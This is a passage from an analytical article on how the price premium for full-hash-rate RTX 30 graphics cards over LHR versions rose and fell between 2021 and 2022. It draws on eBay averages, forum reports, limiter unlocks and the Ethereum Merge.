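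A full-rate 3060 Ti mined about 18 MH/s faster than an LHR card running at 70%. At the November 2021 income of $0.082 per MH/s a day, this would have earned a miner an extra $1.48 a day and repaid a $400 premium in 270 days. A full-rate 3080 mined 29 MH/s faster and would have repaid a premium of $300–400 in 125–166 days. TechSpot calculated in July that a miner would need 355 days, on average, to recover the whole price of a new card. By that standard, neither premium was unusually high, but the 3060 Ti's would have looked risky to anyone who expected Ethereum mining to end in early 2022.

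### Price per megahash

If both versions of a card cost the same per megahash, that would suggest miners were setting both prices. The table uses the August prices and Minerstat's full hash rates from 2 September.

| Card | Price | Usable hash rate (MH/s) | Price per MH/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti, LHR at 70% | About $850 | 42.1 | About $20 |
| RTX 3060 Ti, full-rate | At least $1,250 | 60.2 | At least $21 |
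| RTX 3080, LHR at 70% | $1,400–1,500 | 68.5 | $20–22 |
| RTX 3080, full-rate | $1,800 or more | 97.9 | $18 or more |

The two versions of the 3060 Ti cost almost the same per megahash per second (MH/s), which is consistent with miners setting the price of both. The LHR 3080 cost about $21 per MH/s at the middle of its price range, compared with $18 for the cheapest full-rate cards. Miners would have done better to buy the full-rate card, which suggests that gamers were setting the price of the LHR 3080.

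The result for the 3060 Ti depends heavily on the partial unlock. At half speed, an $850 LHR card would have cost $28 per MH/s, far more than the full-rate version. The match at 70% is evidence that miners influenced prices only if they knew about the unlock and trusted it. The remaining difference in cost per MH/s between the two versions is too small to interpret, since it would have disappeared if the typical LHR card had sold for $875 instead of $850.

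The 3080 result is weaker because "$1,800 or more" has no upper limit. Both versions would have cost the same per megahash if full-rate cards had sold for $2,000–2,140, which is consistent with TechSpot's figures.

Wilson's StockX prices, which are probably all for full-rate cards, offer another check. From June to August, the 3060 Ti averaged $1,027 there and the 3080 averaged $1,661, both well below TechSpot's eBay figures. But StockX prices were generally lower. The RTX 3090, which had only one version, averaged $2,308 on StockX and about $2,720 across TechSpot's three summer surveys. Raising the other two prices in the same proportion gives about $1,210 for a full-rate 3060 Ti and $1,960 for a full-rate 3080. The premiums would then be about 42% and 35%, and both full-rate cards would cost about $20 per MH/s, which would leave only a small gap between the two versions of the 3080. This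 adjustment is rough because it assumes the difference between the two markets was the same for every model and throughout the summer.

Prices of other LHR cards support the idea that gamers set prices at the upper end of the range. In August, the 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti sold for $1,170 and $1,815. At the limited hash rates Tom's Hardware listed in March 2022, these prices come to about $23 and $24 per MH/s, more than for either version of the 3060 Ti. A miner comparing cards by hash rate alone would have had little reason to buy them.

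The evidence that miners set the prices of both versions of the 3060 Ti is reasonably good. Gamers probably set the price of the LHR 3080, but the data are also consistent with miners setting the prices of both 3080 versions.

### Why average prices hide the premium

Tom's Hardware explained in its October figures that many eBay sellers did not state which version they were selling, so its averages combine both. TechSpot's monthly averages also combine both versions. The table below lists TechSpot's averages from its July, August, September, October and final 2021 updates (TechSpot, 2021). The 3070 Ti is included for comparison.

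| Average eBay price, 2021 | RTX 3060 Ti | RTX 3070 | RTX 3080 | RTX 3070 Ti (LHR only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | $1,255 | $1,261 | $1,948 | $1,323 |
| July | $1,012 | $1,075 | $1,623 | $1,085 |
| August | $952 | $1,228 | $1,643 | $1,170 |
| September | $866 | $1,180 | $1,673 | $1,191 |
| October | $860 | $1,121 | $1,534 | $1,151 |
| November | $946 | $1,170 | $1,584 | $1,227 |
| December | $965 | $1,099 | $1,693 | $1,268 |

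Between July and September, the average price of the 3060 Ti fell by 14%, from $1,012 to $866. The average could have fallen this much without either version getting cheaper, because it also depends on the mix of the two. If LHR cards sold for $850 and full-rate cards for $1,250 throughout, a drop in the share of full-rate cards from 41% to 4% would produce the same decline.

The actual change in the mix was probably smaller. A full-rate share of 4% seems low when about a quarter of the cards were full-rate a month earlier. TechSpot also estimated that mining profitability fell by about 25% in the month to September, so some of the decline was probably a real fall in prices. Growing supply and competition from the RX 6600 XT may also have contributed. But the 3070 Ti became 10% more expensive over the same two months, so a general fall in LHR prices is an unlikely explanation.

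Average prices that mix LHR and full-rate cards can still give a minimum for the premium. In August, the 3070 averaged $1,228 and the 3070 Ti $1,170, even though the 3070 Ti was about 7% faster in Tom's Hardware's game tests. An LHR 3070 was slower than a 3070 Ti in both games and mining, so it should not have cost more than $1,170. The cheaper LHR cards could only lower the 3070 average, so full-rate 3070s must have averaged at least $1,228, a premium of at least 5%. If the LHR 3070 was cheaper than the 3070 Ti in proportion to their MSRPs, it cost about $975, and the premium was at least 26%.

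By December, the order had reversed, and the 3070 Ti cost 15% more than the 3070. Either LHR cards had become a larger share of 3070 sales or the premium for unrestricted cards had shrunk, but the averages don't show which.

The cause of price changes at the start of the period is also uncertain. In early June, Tom's Hardware found that prices for the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 had fallen by 8.5–12.6% since mid-May, compared with 4.4% for the unrestricted 3090. It pointed out that the first three were now shipping with the limiter. But few LHR cards had reached shops by then, and mining income had just collapsed, so the mix of LHR and unrestricted cards was probably not the main cause.

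Unpaid auctions may also have distorted eBay prices. In Hardwareluxx's *Mining Hardware und Software Smalltalk-Thread*, a German forum discussion, one seller described a full-rate 3070 that appeared to sell for €1,500, but the buyer refused to pay. The seller said new accounts often bid up prices this way. If such bids were more common on full-rate cards, eBay data would overstate the premium, but one anecdote is not enough to tell whether they were.

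eBay was also a small part of the market. Tom's Hardware estimated that it handled about 30,000 graphics cards in the first quarter of 2021, when manufacturers sold around 2.8 million. This matters less than it might seem, because other sellers' prices were generally within 10–15% of eBay's, according to Tom's Hardware. That is still a wide margin compared with a premium of 20–47%.

### What miners could buy instead

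Miners had two main alternatives to paying extra for a full-rate GeForce card, both of which should have limited the premium. They could buy an AMD card, or buy an LHR card and mine something other than Ethereum.

AMD did not restrict mining on its cards. The RX 5700 XT, a 2019 model with an MSRP of $400, mined almost as fast as a full-rate 3070, according to TechSpot. Used ones sold for an average of $762 in July and $1,007 in November. At those prices they were cheaper than most new full-rate 3070s, but they were worth less to gamers when mining ended.

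Miners bought newer AMD cards too. Unnamed retailers told TechSpot in September that miners were taking more interest in the RX 6600 XT. In October, one suggested, based on buying patterns, that miners had bought up the cheapest models of the slower RX 6600 and left the expensive ones for gamers. In December, an industry contact called a new 12 GB version of Nvidia's older RTX 2060 a "card for mining". Some miners in China had bought gaming laptops early in the year, but there are no reliable figures for how many laptop chips they used, whether in laptops or converted into desktop cards.

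Ravencoin or Ergo paid better than Ethereum on some cards in August. In September, one user claimed in *LHR and Scalper Pricing* (Channel_4, 2021), a discussion on the forum of the card maker EVGA, that other coins brought in more than 90% of what Ethereum did and that the limiter was therefore "pointless".

August prices suggest that most miners disagreed. If an LHR card could reliably earn 90% as much as a full-rate one, a miner should pay a premium of no more than 10% of the full-rate card's mining value. For a $1,250 3060 Ti, that would be $125, less than a third of the $400 difference on eBay. But the smaller coins' networks could absorb far fewer miners, and each miner earned less as more joined, which a snapshot of profitability does not show. TechSpot observed this in August, and in September it found that income had fallen more sharply for cards that earned most from coins other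 than Ethereum, including LHR cards.

### The premium from September to December

No other dated pair of prices is available for 2021 from StockX, shops or markets outside the United States. StockX listed some LHR cards as separate products, including an Asus RTX 3080 with a retail price of $1,120, but that listing includes no dated sale from that year. StockX also published an average of $2,000 for the 3080 Founders Edition, but the figure is undated and that card had no LHR version. The remaining evidence consists of general statements and indirect comparisons.

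On 19 September, a user in the EVGA forum discussion wrote that some used full-rate 3080s could sell for $600 more than new LHR cards, which would be well above the $300–400 minimum from August. The user gave no listings, and "some" may refer to the most expensive sales. Another user reported that 3080s in Romania often cost more than 3080 Tis, despite the 3080 Ti's much higher MSRP. Because the 3080 Ti came only with the limiter, this is consistent with a substantial premium for unrestricted cards, though the same user called Romanian prices chaotic.

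In its October update, TechSpot advised gamers to choose LHR cards because they were "at times" available at slightly better prices, which suggests a smaller difference. But TechSpot was offering buying advice and gave no figures, so this is weak evidence that the premium had narrowed. Mining profitability had risen by 25–30% in the previous month, which should have widened the premium. Tom's Hardware remarked more generally in its October data that full-rate cards usually sold for higher prices.

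Cards with only one version give a better idea of the direction. If miners were paying more to avoid the limiter, unrestricted cards should have gained on cards that had always been restricted. TechSpot's averages show such a change:

| Model | Limiter | July to November 2021 | November to December 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radeon RX 6700 XT | No | +34% | −8% |
| Radeon RX 5700 XT (used) | No | +32% | −11% |
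| GeForce RTX 3090 | No | +20% | −7% |
| GeForce RTX 3070 Ti | Yes | +13% | +3% |
| GeForce RTX 3080 Ti | Yes | +1% | +3% |

Between July and November, as mining income recovered, all three unrestricted cards rose in price faster than the two restricted ones. In the month to December, mining profitability fell by 10–20%, and the unrestricted cards became cheaper while the restricted ones became slightly more expensive. The premium for an unrestricted card over an otherwise identical restricted one probably grew until November and then began to shrink. The five cards are different models with different supplies and different appeal to gamers, so these price changes are not estimates of the premium.

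The premium remained at the end of the year. Reporting on December's eBay sales, Tom's Hardware wrote that full-rate versions of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 "definitely carry a price premium". It again published only combined averages, which were $1,007 for the 3060 Ti, $1,179 for the 3070 and $1,783 for the 3080.

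## The premium shrinks and the limiter is unlocked, January to August 2022

Full-rate cards lost most of their advantage for miners in the first half of 2022. Mining income had halved by February, and in May new software let most LHR cards mine at full speed. It is unclear how far the premium had fallen by then. The only two price comparisons from this period come from forum users, with the full-rate RTX 3060 Ti priced $100 above the LHR version in one and $300 above it in the other.

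### Mining income and card prices fall

Ether cost about $3,700 at the start of January and about $2,700 when Tom's Hardware published its January price survey in early February. By then a card mining at 60 MH/s, such as a full-rate 3060 Ti or 3070, cleared less than $2 a day, and an RTX 3090 less than $4. According to TechSpot (2022), mining profitability fell by about 15% in the month to January and by another 15–30% for most cards in the following month, for a total decline of more than 50% since October. Miners were still adding hardware to the network, though more slowly than before December, so each card's share of the income kept shrinking.

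Card prices followed later. The average eBay price fell by 11% in February, and Tom's Hardware found no model that had held its January price. By the end of June, prices for current cards had fallen 57% since the start of the year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Graphics Card Prices Slid Another 14% in June, Down 57% Since January* (2022). The table gives the site's monthly averages.

| Average eBay price, 2022 | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
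|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti (both versions) | $923 | $847 | $754 | $657 | $579 | $461 |
| RTX 3070 (both versions) | $1,086 | $988 | $858 | $777 | $641 | $518 |
| RTX 3080 (both versions) | $1,613 | $1,440 | $1,283 | $1,114 | $899 | $728 |
| RTX 3070 Ti (LHR only) | $1,179 | $1,001 | $880 | $779 | $710 | $620 |
| RTX 3080 Ti (LHR only) | $1,874 | $1,721 | $1,531 | $1,291 | $1,134 | $956 |
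| RTX 3090 (never limited) | $2,609 | $2,341 | $2,111 | $1,770 | $1,438 | $1,098 |

In February, most cards cost only slightly less than at their previous low in July 2021, although mining profitability had roughly halved since then. If miners had still been setting most prices, cards should have become much cheaper. TechSpot thought sellers were working through a backlog of ordinary demand, which would mean gamers were now the marginal buyers of many models. Cards that people bought mainly for mining lost value faster. The used RX 5700 XT fell 43%, from $900 in December to $516 in April, while the RTX 3070 fell 27%.

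### Two conflicting pairs of prices

The first pair of prices comes from legcramp, a user of the computer hardware forum HardForum, who gave eBay prices of $800 for an LHR 3060 Ti and $900 for a full-rate one, a premium of 12.5%. The user reported no difference for the 3080, and wrote that full-rate cards had lost about 30% since the end of 2021 and that specific demand for them "doesn't really exist anymore".

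The post is undated but was probably written in late February or early March. Two pages later in the same discussion, users were looking at a new 3070 Ti for $869 and an RX 6600 XT for $500. TechSpot (2022) listed similar minimum prices at the US retailer Newegg in March, $850 and $500, whereas the cheapest 3070 Ti had cost $940 in February. An average 3060 Ti price between $800 and $900 also fits February and the first half of March, but not later.

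The post seems to combine one user's figures with another's reply. It also links to StockX pages for an EVGA LHR 3060 Ti and a full-rate Founders Edition, followed by "You're right on the 3080 though". The person replying apparently agreed that the premium had disappeared on the 3080, but not that it had almost disappeared on the 3060 Ti.

The second pair of prices is from about 25 March. A user in the HardForum thread *[H] Stock Alerts, Tips & Tears 2025*, which was already running in 2022 despite its current title, wrote that full-rate cards still commanded "a decent premium". The user's example was again the 3060 Ti on eBay, at about $600 for the LHR version and $900 for the full-rate one. That is a premium of 50%, about the same as in August 2021.

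| RTX 3060 Ti on eBay | LHR | Full-rate | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February or early March 2022 (legcramp) | $800 | $900 | $100, or 12.5% |
| About 25 March 2022 (HardForum thread) | About $600 | About $900 | About $300, or 50% |

The two readings differ only in the LHR price. Part of that difference could be real, because March was the first month in which large US shops had every RTX 30 card in stock, and most of the new cards were LHR. Newegg's cheapest 3060 Ti cost $630, so an LHR card at $800 on eBay was soon a bad purchase. Full-rate cards had no comparable new supply to lower their price.

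The averages fit the smaller premium more easily. New 3060 Tis sold for an average of $808 on eBay in mid-March, according to TechSpot. If LHR cards cost $600 and full-rate ones $900, more than two thirds of those sales would have been full-rate cards, compared with about a quarter the previous August. The share could have risen that much, since buyers had little reason to get an LHR card on eBay when shops sold them for less. But the user may have compared the cheapest LHR listings with asking prices that few people paid. Others in the thread complained that eBay sellers had not matched the shops' lower prices, and one suspected that some sellers did not know LHR cards could now reach 74% of the full rate.

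Some buyers still wanted full-rate cards. SunnyD, writing two pages after the $100 figure, had bought a card only "because it's FHR" (full hash rate) and planned to pass it on to a brother who had started mining. But miners quoted by Notebookcheck said they had bought LHR cards anyway, and one was mining with about 20 of them.

No other dated pair of prices is available for January to August 2022. Each of the two readings is one person's impression of eBay prices, with no list of sales to support it.

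### What the missing speed was worth

A miner could not easily justify even the smaller premium. In early February, a card mining at 60 MH/s cleared at most $2 a day. An LHR 3060 Ti running at 70% of the full rate was 18 MH/s slower than an unrestricted one, which reduced its earnings by at most $0.60 a day. A $100 premium therefore took at least about 167 days to earn back, and a $300 premium at least 500 days.

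The Merge took place on 15 September, 198 days after 1 March. A miner who paid $100 extra on 1 March could have earned at most $119 from the additional speed by then if income had not fallen and LHR cards had stayed at 70% of full speed. But income fell, and the full unlock arrived after 67 days, when the additional speed had earned at most $40. A miner who paid $300 extra on 25 March had earned at most $26 from the additional speed when the unlock arrived.

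The full price of a card was no easier to recover than the premium. A full-rate 3060 Ti bought for $900 on 1 March would have earned at most about $400 by the Merge, so its owner needed to resell it for at least about $500 to break even. The average eBay price had already fallen to $461 in June. The newer RTX 3080 Ti earned less than $3 a day in April, and TechSpot (2022) calculated that it would take more than 400 days to pay for itself even at its MSRP.

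Gamers had probably become the marginal buyers of both versions of the 3080, which would explain why there was no premium in the first reading. The reply in that post estimated the payback time of a 3080 at a year and a half, and few miners would have bid on those terms.

### The full unlock in May

On 7 May 2022, the mining software company NiceHash announced that one of its programs could run most LHR cards at full Ethereum mining speed. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported that a YouTube reviewer had confirmed the result. A rival program, NBMiner, offered a full unlock by the next day, according to the title of an EVGA forum thread.

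The exceptions were the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB version of the RTX 3080, both released in January 2022 with a revised limiter. NiceHash brought both cards to 90% of their full speed on 19 May, as TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported.

The unlocked rates in the table come from Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) and apply to cards tuned for mining. The limited rates are those the site listed in March. The last column is the gain multiplied by $0.033 a day and by the 131 days between the full unlock and the Merge.

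| Model | Limited rate (MH/s) | Unlocked rate (MH/s) | Most the gain could earn by the Merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | 34 | 50 | $70 |
| RTX 3060 Ti | 42 | 60 | $80 |
| RTX 3070 | 43 | 60 | $75 |
| RTX 3070 Ti | 51 | 81 | $130 |
| RTX 3080 | 66 | 98 | $140 |
| RTX 3080 Ti | 77 | 120 | $190 |

These amounts are too high, because they are calculated as if February's income lasted until September. By the end of June, Bitcoin and ether had fallen to their lowest prices since January 2021, and Tom's Hardware estimated that many recent cards were barely covering their electricity costs. The 3080 Ti figure is also probably too high for Nvidia's Founders Edition, which ran hot and was unlikely to exceed 110 MH/s.

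### Did LHR cards become more expensive?

Some gamers feared that the unlock would lead miners to buy LHR cards again and raise their price. In the EVGA discussion, one user hoped it would not lead miners and scalpers to "buy in bulk" again. jaredbyoung (2022), in *NBminer has unlocked LHR 100%*, replied that supply had largely caught up with demand, and that a card took about nine months to pay for itself while Ethereum might stop using miners within two or three months. TechRadar, in *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked*, also expected no new shortage or price rise. Lal (2022), in *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3000 series LHR mining limit gets fully bypassed*, thought the unlock might instead affect the resale value of full-rate cards, which still "often sell for a premium".

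LHR cards became cheaper. The 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti are the best test of how unlocking affected prices, because they were sold only with the limiter and gained the most speed when it was unlocked. Their average eBay prices fell 9% and 12% from April to May, and another 13% and 16% in June. New cards also got cheaper. Newegg's lowest price for a 3070 Ti fell from $770 in April to $700 in May and $670 in July, according to TechSpot.

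The unlock could still have made the decline smaller. Between April and June, the 3070 Ti lost 20% and the 3080 Ti 26%, compared with 38% for the unrestricted RTX 3090. But the RTX 3050 lost only 15%, even though it was a poor mining card and never reached its full speed. Cards that appealed mainly to gamers held their value better, with or without a full unlock.

### How quickly the remaining gap closed

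There are no paired prices from after 7 May, so the best available evidence is a comparison of eBay and shop prices. By spring, new cards in shops were mostly LHR, while eBay sales included both versions. If buyers still paid extra for full-rate cards, the eBay averages of the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 should have been high relative to shop prices. The 3070 Ti and 3080 Ti were sold only as LHR cards, so their prices show how far eBay and shops differed for other reasons.

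The table shows how far Tom's Hardware's average eBay price for each month was above or below the lowest Newegg price in TechSpot's update for that month.

| eBay average relative to cheapest new card | March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | +20% | +13% | +3% | −8% |
| RTX 3070 | 0% | +6% | −3% | −11% |
| RTX 3080 | +17% | +11% | +6% | −5% |
| RTX 3070 Ti (LHR only) | +4% | +1% | +1% | −9% |
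| RTX 3080 Ti (LHR only) | +7% | +7% | −6% | −4% |
| Average of first three minus average of last two (percentage points) | 7 | 6 | 4 | −1 |

In March and April, the models with two versions were 6–7 percentage points more expensive on eBay than expected from the comparison with LHR-only cards. TechSpot's own eBay averages, which cover only new cards, give larger differences of 9 points in March and 12 in April. The difference had narrowed by May and disappeared by June.

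The premium implied by these figures depends on what share of the cards sold on eBay were full-rate. If the share was between a quarter and a half, a difference of 6–7 points implies an average premium of roughly 13–27% across the three models. This range is between the two forum readings and suggests that the premium had not vanished before the unlock. By this measure, the remaining premium disappeared within about two months of the announcement.

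The estimate is fragile because each shop price is a single listing, which one promotion can move by several percentage points. The 3070 shows no excess in March. Tom's Hardware's averages also include used cards, and many of the cards that miners were selling by May were probably full-rate 3060 Tis, 3070s and 3080s. An influx of worn cards would lower the averages for those models even if buyers still preferred a full-rate card to a limited one in the same condition.

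Shop stock in June is at least consistent with the price gap having closed. In *30 Series Cards In Stock Update Thread. Some With Instant Rebate!*, kraade and DoctorDothraki (2022) reported that on 16 June EVGA's online store had both the LHR and full-rate versions of one RTX 3080 model in stock at the same time, possibly for the first time. Another user found this funny because full-rate 3080s had "essentially" gone out of production a year earlier. A third attributed it to the unlock. The discussion gives no prices, but a year earlier miners would have left few full-rate cards in stock.

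In July, thousands of cards were unsold, and Nvidia temporarily cut the prices of its most expensive models. TechSpot still did not list the two versions separately, so the premium in July and August is unknown.

### Separating the causes

Four changes could have narrowed the premium between August 2021 and June 2022: lower mining income, the approaching Merge, the unlocks and better supply.

Lower mining income was probably the most important cause of the decline before May. Profitability rose between July and August 2021, but by February it was about half its July level. If the August premium of about $400 on the 3060 Ti had fallen in proportion to income, it would have been below $200 by February, which would explain at least two thirds of the fall to legcramp's $100. If the later $300 figure is correct, the premium fell proportionally less than income, and lower income is enough to explain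 the decline.

The sooner miners expected the Merge, the more it reduced the premium. On 1 March, someone who expected mining to stop at the end of June would have valued the missing speed of an LHR 3060 Ti at about $70, while someone who correctly expected it to stop in mid-September would have valued it at $119. Ethereum's developers had postponed the change before, so both expectations were reasonable. CoinDesk's *GPUs Get Cheaper as Ethereum’s Switch to Proof-of-Stake Gets Closer* (2022) linked the Merge to a 37% drop in asking prices on eBay, but measured it from May 2021, when mining income was near its peak. Much of the drop therefore had other causes.

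Price changes in March suggest that mining income was not the only influence on card prices. Ether rose from about $2,900 to nearly $3,250 that month and mining profitability barely changed, yet the average eBay price fell by about 12%. Tom's Hardware attributed the continuing decline to better supply, weaker buying by miners and the coming Merge.

Better supply could move the premium in either direction. More LHR cards in shops lowered the price gamers paid, which by itself would widen the premium as long as miners still set the full-rate price. This may have happened to the 3060 Ti in March. But miners could also find more unrestricted AMD cards. eBay sales of the RX 6700 XT rose by 43% in March while its price fell by 18%, which gave miners less reason to pay extra for a full-rate GeForce card.

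The partial unlock came before the August 2021 prices, so it explains little of the later change, except to the extent that more buyers learned of it.

The full unlock should have removed almost all of the remaining premium, but it coincided with a collapse in mining demand that could have had the same effect. In its May survey, Tom's Hardware wrote that demand from miners had "effectively evaporated" and that many were selling their cards. The sell-off may have started before the unlock, in April, when the site saw more older cards for sale and prices fell by around 15% in a month. Cards whose mining speed the unlock did not change lost the most between April and June, with the RTX 3090 down 38% and the RX 5700 XT down 43%, while the 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 lost 30–35%. Full-rate cards would therefore probably have lost most of their remaining premium by June even if the limiter had stayed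 in place, and these prices are not enough to determine how much of the loss was due to the unlock.

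## After Ethereum stopped using miners, September 2022 onward

On 15 September 2022, Ethereum switched to proof of stake, which rewards people who lock up coins instead of people who run computing hardware. The change, called the Merge, immediately ended all Ethereum mining income. If neither version of a card can earn money, both should sell for what gamers will pay, so the model predicts a premium near zero. This prediction is hard to test because the main price trackers still did not separate the two versions.

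### Where the miners went

Miners could still use their cards to mine smaller proof-of-work coins. *The PoW Landscape in the Aftermath of The Merge* (Kiffer, Skorik and colleagues, 2023) measured how many did. A week before the Merge, Ethereum's hash rate was about 874 terahashes (874 million megahashes) per second. Because other coins use different calculations, the researchers converted those coins' hash rates into Ethereum equivalents, using the speeds of 12 popular graphics cards. They chose the conversion that gave the lowest result, so their figures are minimums.

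| Coin | Increase by 15 September 2022 (TH/s, Ethereum equivalent) | Share of Ethereum's former hash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum Classic | 227 | 26% |
| Ergo | 50 | 6% |
| EthereumPoW (new) | 46 | 5% |
| Ravencoin | 22 | 2% |
| Ethereum Fair (new) | 6 | 1% |
| All affected coins | 358 | 41% |

Most of these miners soon gave up. By 1 March 2023, the additional hash rate on the five named coins had fallen to about 12% of Ethereum's former total.

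The five coins that miners moved to were too small to support more of them. Ethereum Classic's hash rate rose from 50 to 308 TH/s in eight days, so a card already mining it would have earned about a sixth as much at an unchanged coin price. Kiffer and colleagues found that five months after the Merge, the same amount of computation earned about one eighth of what it had on Ethereum. The five coins then had about a fifth of Ethereum's old hash rate, including miners who were there before the Merge, so together they were paying miners only 2–3% of what Ethereum had paid.

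Income from GPU mining rarely covered the electricity. Tom's Hardware's *GPU Mining No Longer Profitable After Ethereum Merge* (2022) reports that on 16 September, with electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, an RTX 3090 made $0.04 a day, an RTX 3080 lost $0.01 and a 3060 Ti lost $0.04. Two days later, most cards were losing at least $0.10 a day. Some miners carried on because they expected coin prices to rise, used the heat at home or believed in the cause, according to forum posts that Kiffer and colleagues read.

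When mining loses money, a full-rate card has no earnings advantage over an LHR one, because the owner of either does best to switch it off. Even with free electricity, the advantage would have been small. The mining calculator WhatToMine lists a 3060 Ti at 140 watts, so a loss of $0.04 a day means the card earned about $0.30 a day before electricity. An LHR card at half speed would have earned about $0.15 less, and the unlocks in May had already closed that gap.

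### Prices before and after the Merge

The table gives average eBay prices from Tom's Hardware. The figures for 15–30 September are calculated from the site's averages and sales counts for the whole month and for the first two weeks.

| eBay average, 2022 | August | 1–14 September | 15–30 September | October | December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | $424 | $390 | $340 | $320 | $332 |
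| RTX 3070 | $463 | $430 | $399 | $376 | $397 |
| RTX 3080 | $665 | $609 | $576 | $562 | $616 |
| RTX 3070 Ti (LHR only) | $547 | $511 | $482 | $459 | $499 |
| RTX 3080 Ti (LHR only) | $836 | $766 | $748 | $755 | $846 |
| RTX 3090 (never limited) | $957 | $897 | $808 | $812 | $867 |
| Radeon RX 5700 XT (never limited) | $276 | $218 | $194 | $177 | $168 |

Every card became cheaper after the Merge, but most of the year's decline had already happened. The 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080 lost 65% of their value between January and October, and 83–90% of that loss came before September.

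Gregable's *GPU Prices leading up to the Ethereum Merge* (2022), a blog post from 17 September, charts eBay sale prices per card and per megahash. TechPowerUp had used Gregable's data to estimate prices per megahash in spring 2021. Gregable noticed a small rise just before the Merge and suggested that thin trading or bargain hunters attracted by the news might explain it. The two-week averages from Tom's Hardware show no such rise, though they could hide one that lasted a few days. Gregable also expected prices to fall "a good bit more". Prices did fall further until October, and then most RTX 30 cards recovered.

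The RTX 3080's price rose 10% between October and December, while mining paid almost nothing. This recovery shows that miners now had little effect on prices. Tom's Hardware suggested that the surplus of RTX 30 cards might have run out, and demand was strong during the November sales.

### Why prices fell before the event

Miners had months to prepare. In mid-2022, Liu reported in *Crypto Miners Start Dumping GPUs, RTX 3080s Listed for $523* that the Ethereum developer Tim Beiko expected the Merge between August and November. Miners who waited until then would have to sell alongside everyone else, so it made sense to sell early. According to Gregable, some kept their GPUs because they doubted that the Merge would happen or thought they could mine another coin.

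GPU prices in Chinese shops showed the same early decline. Cao's *Ethereum Merge pushes GPU prices in China to ‘lowest level’* cites a Shanghai merchant who said the RTX 3080 had dropped from about 8,000 to 5,000 yuan in three months. Another merchant described a customer who had paid 9,400 yuan for a 3080 in late 2021 and now had to sell it for less than half, although that model was "not suitable for mining". If it was an LHR card, as the description suggests, limited cards lost a great deal of value too. The merchants also blamed weak demand for new computers during the pandemic.

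The other reason to sell was the next GeForce generation, the RTX 40 series, which Nvidia announced on 20 September, five days after the Merge. Tom's Hardware found that much of September's decline came shortly after the announcement. Judging by new-card prices, the announcement directly affected mainly expensive models. According to TechSpot, the cheapest new RTX 3090 fell 21% between August and September, from $1,220 to $960. The 3070 fell only 4%, and the 3080 rose 1%. The cheapest RTX 40 card announced cost $900, so it did not compete directly with those models.

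The used RX 5700 XT gives a better idea of the Merge's own effect, because TechSpot considered it almost exclusively a miner's card by then. Its price fell 30% between August and the second half of September, more than that of any GeForce card in the table. About 70% of that drop happened by the first half of September, before the Merge.

The expected flood of used mining cards was slow to appear. A week after the Merge, TechSpot saw no large increase in eBay sales. Counts from Tom's Hardware suggest that sales had risen sharply by the end of the month, from about 29 RTX 3080s a day in the first half of September to 70 in the second. But sales of the RX 5700 XT did not rise, so much of the increase may have come from gamers selling their old cards to upgrade to the RTX 40 series.

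### Did any premium remain?

The best available test is to continue the spring comparison between eBay and shop prices. If a premium remained, the three models sold in both versions would look expensive on eBay, but by June they no longer did. The shop prices below come from TechSpot for August and September and from Tom's Hardware for October.

| eBay average relative to new card in shops, 2022 | August | September | October |
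|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 Ti | −6% | −15% | −16% |
| RTX 3070 | −11% | −18% | −26% |
| RTX 3080 | −9% | −21% | −20% |
| RTX 3070 Ti (LHR only) | −12% | −19% | −24% |
| RTX 3080 Ti (LHR only) | −4% | −6% | −25% |
| Average of first three minus average of last two (percentage points) | −1 | −6 | +3 |

The difference fluctuates around zero, as the model predicts, but the test is too coarse to detect a small premium. If between a quarter and half of the cards sold were full-rate, an error of 5 points could hide a premium or discount of 10–20%, or roughly $30–60 on a 3060 Ti in October. A gap as large as the $400 of August 2021 is very unlikely.

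Prices for the RTX 3090 and 3080 Ti support the same conclusion. The two cards perform almost identically in games, but only the 3080 Ti had the limiter. In the first half of October 2021, the 3090 cost 48% more on eBay, according to Tom's Hardware. The difference fell to 15% in June 2022 and 2% in December, about the same as the 3090's lead in game tests. This is only an indirect measure of the premium, because the 3090 also has twice the memory and faced closer competition from the new RTX 4090. Still, buyers in December paid very little to avoid the limiter.

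No dated pair of full-rate and LHR prices is available from after the Merge. In an undated eBay advertisement, *HP RTX 3060 Ti 8GB GDDR6 GPU*, the seller asks $340 for a used "Non-LHR" card and admits having mined with it. If the advertisement dates from autumn 2022, the asking price was close to the average for all 3060 Tis, but the card may not have sold for that much.

### A discount for mining wear?

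Once mining income was gone, the premium could even have turned negative. A cautious gamer might have preferred an LHR card at the same price because it was less likely to be worn from mining.

While mining was still profitable, concern about wear did not outweigh the extra speed. An undated post in TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Ethereum*, evidently from early 2022, puts a new LHR RTX 3080 at about $1,500 and used full-rate ones at $1,900 or more. Miners were apparently willing to pay at least 27% more for a used full-rate card than for a new LHR one.

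Buyers later discussed wear in the forum thread *Should You Buy a Used Graphics Card?*, which predates the RTX 40 launch. Some guessed that miners had used LHR cards less heavily, but one person replied that unlocking software had made the label a poor guide to a card's history. Millions of cards also changed hands with no record of their use.

The September figure of −6 points in the table above could reflect a discount on full-rate cards, but the October figure is positive. There is no good evidence that full-rate cards sold for less than LHR cards in the same condition.

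### Nvidia removes the limiter

About a month after the Merge, Nvidia removed the limiter from its drivers. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported on 13 October that version 522.25 for Windows no longer slowed mining and that the release notes did not mention the change. According to KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver*, Linux version 520.56.06 had no limiter either.

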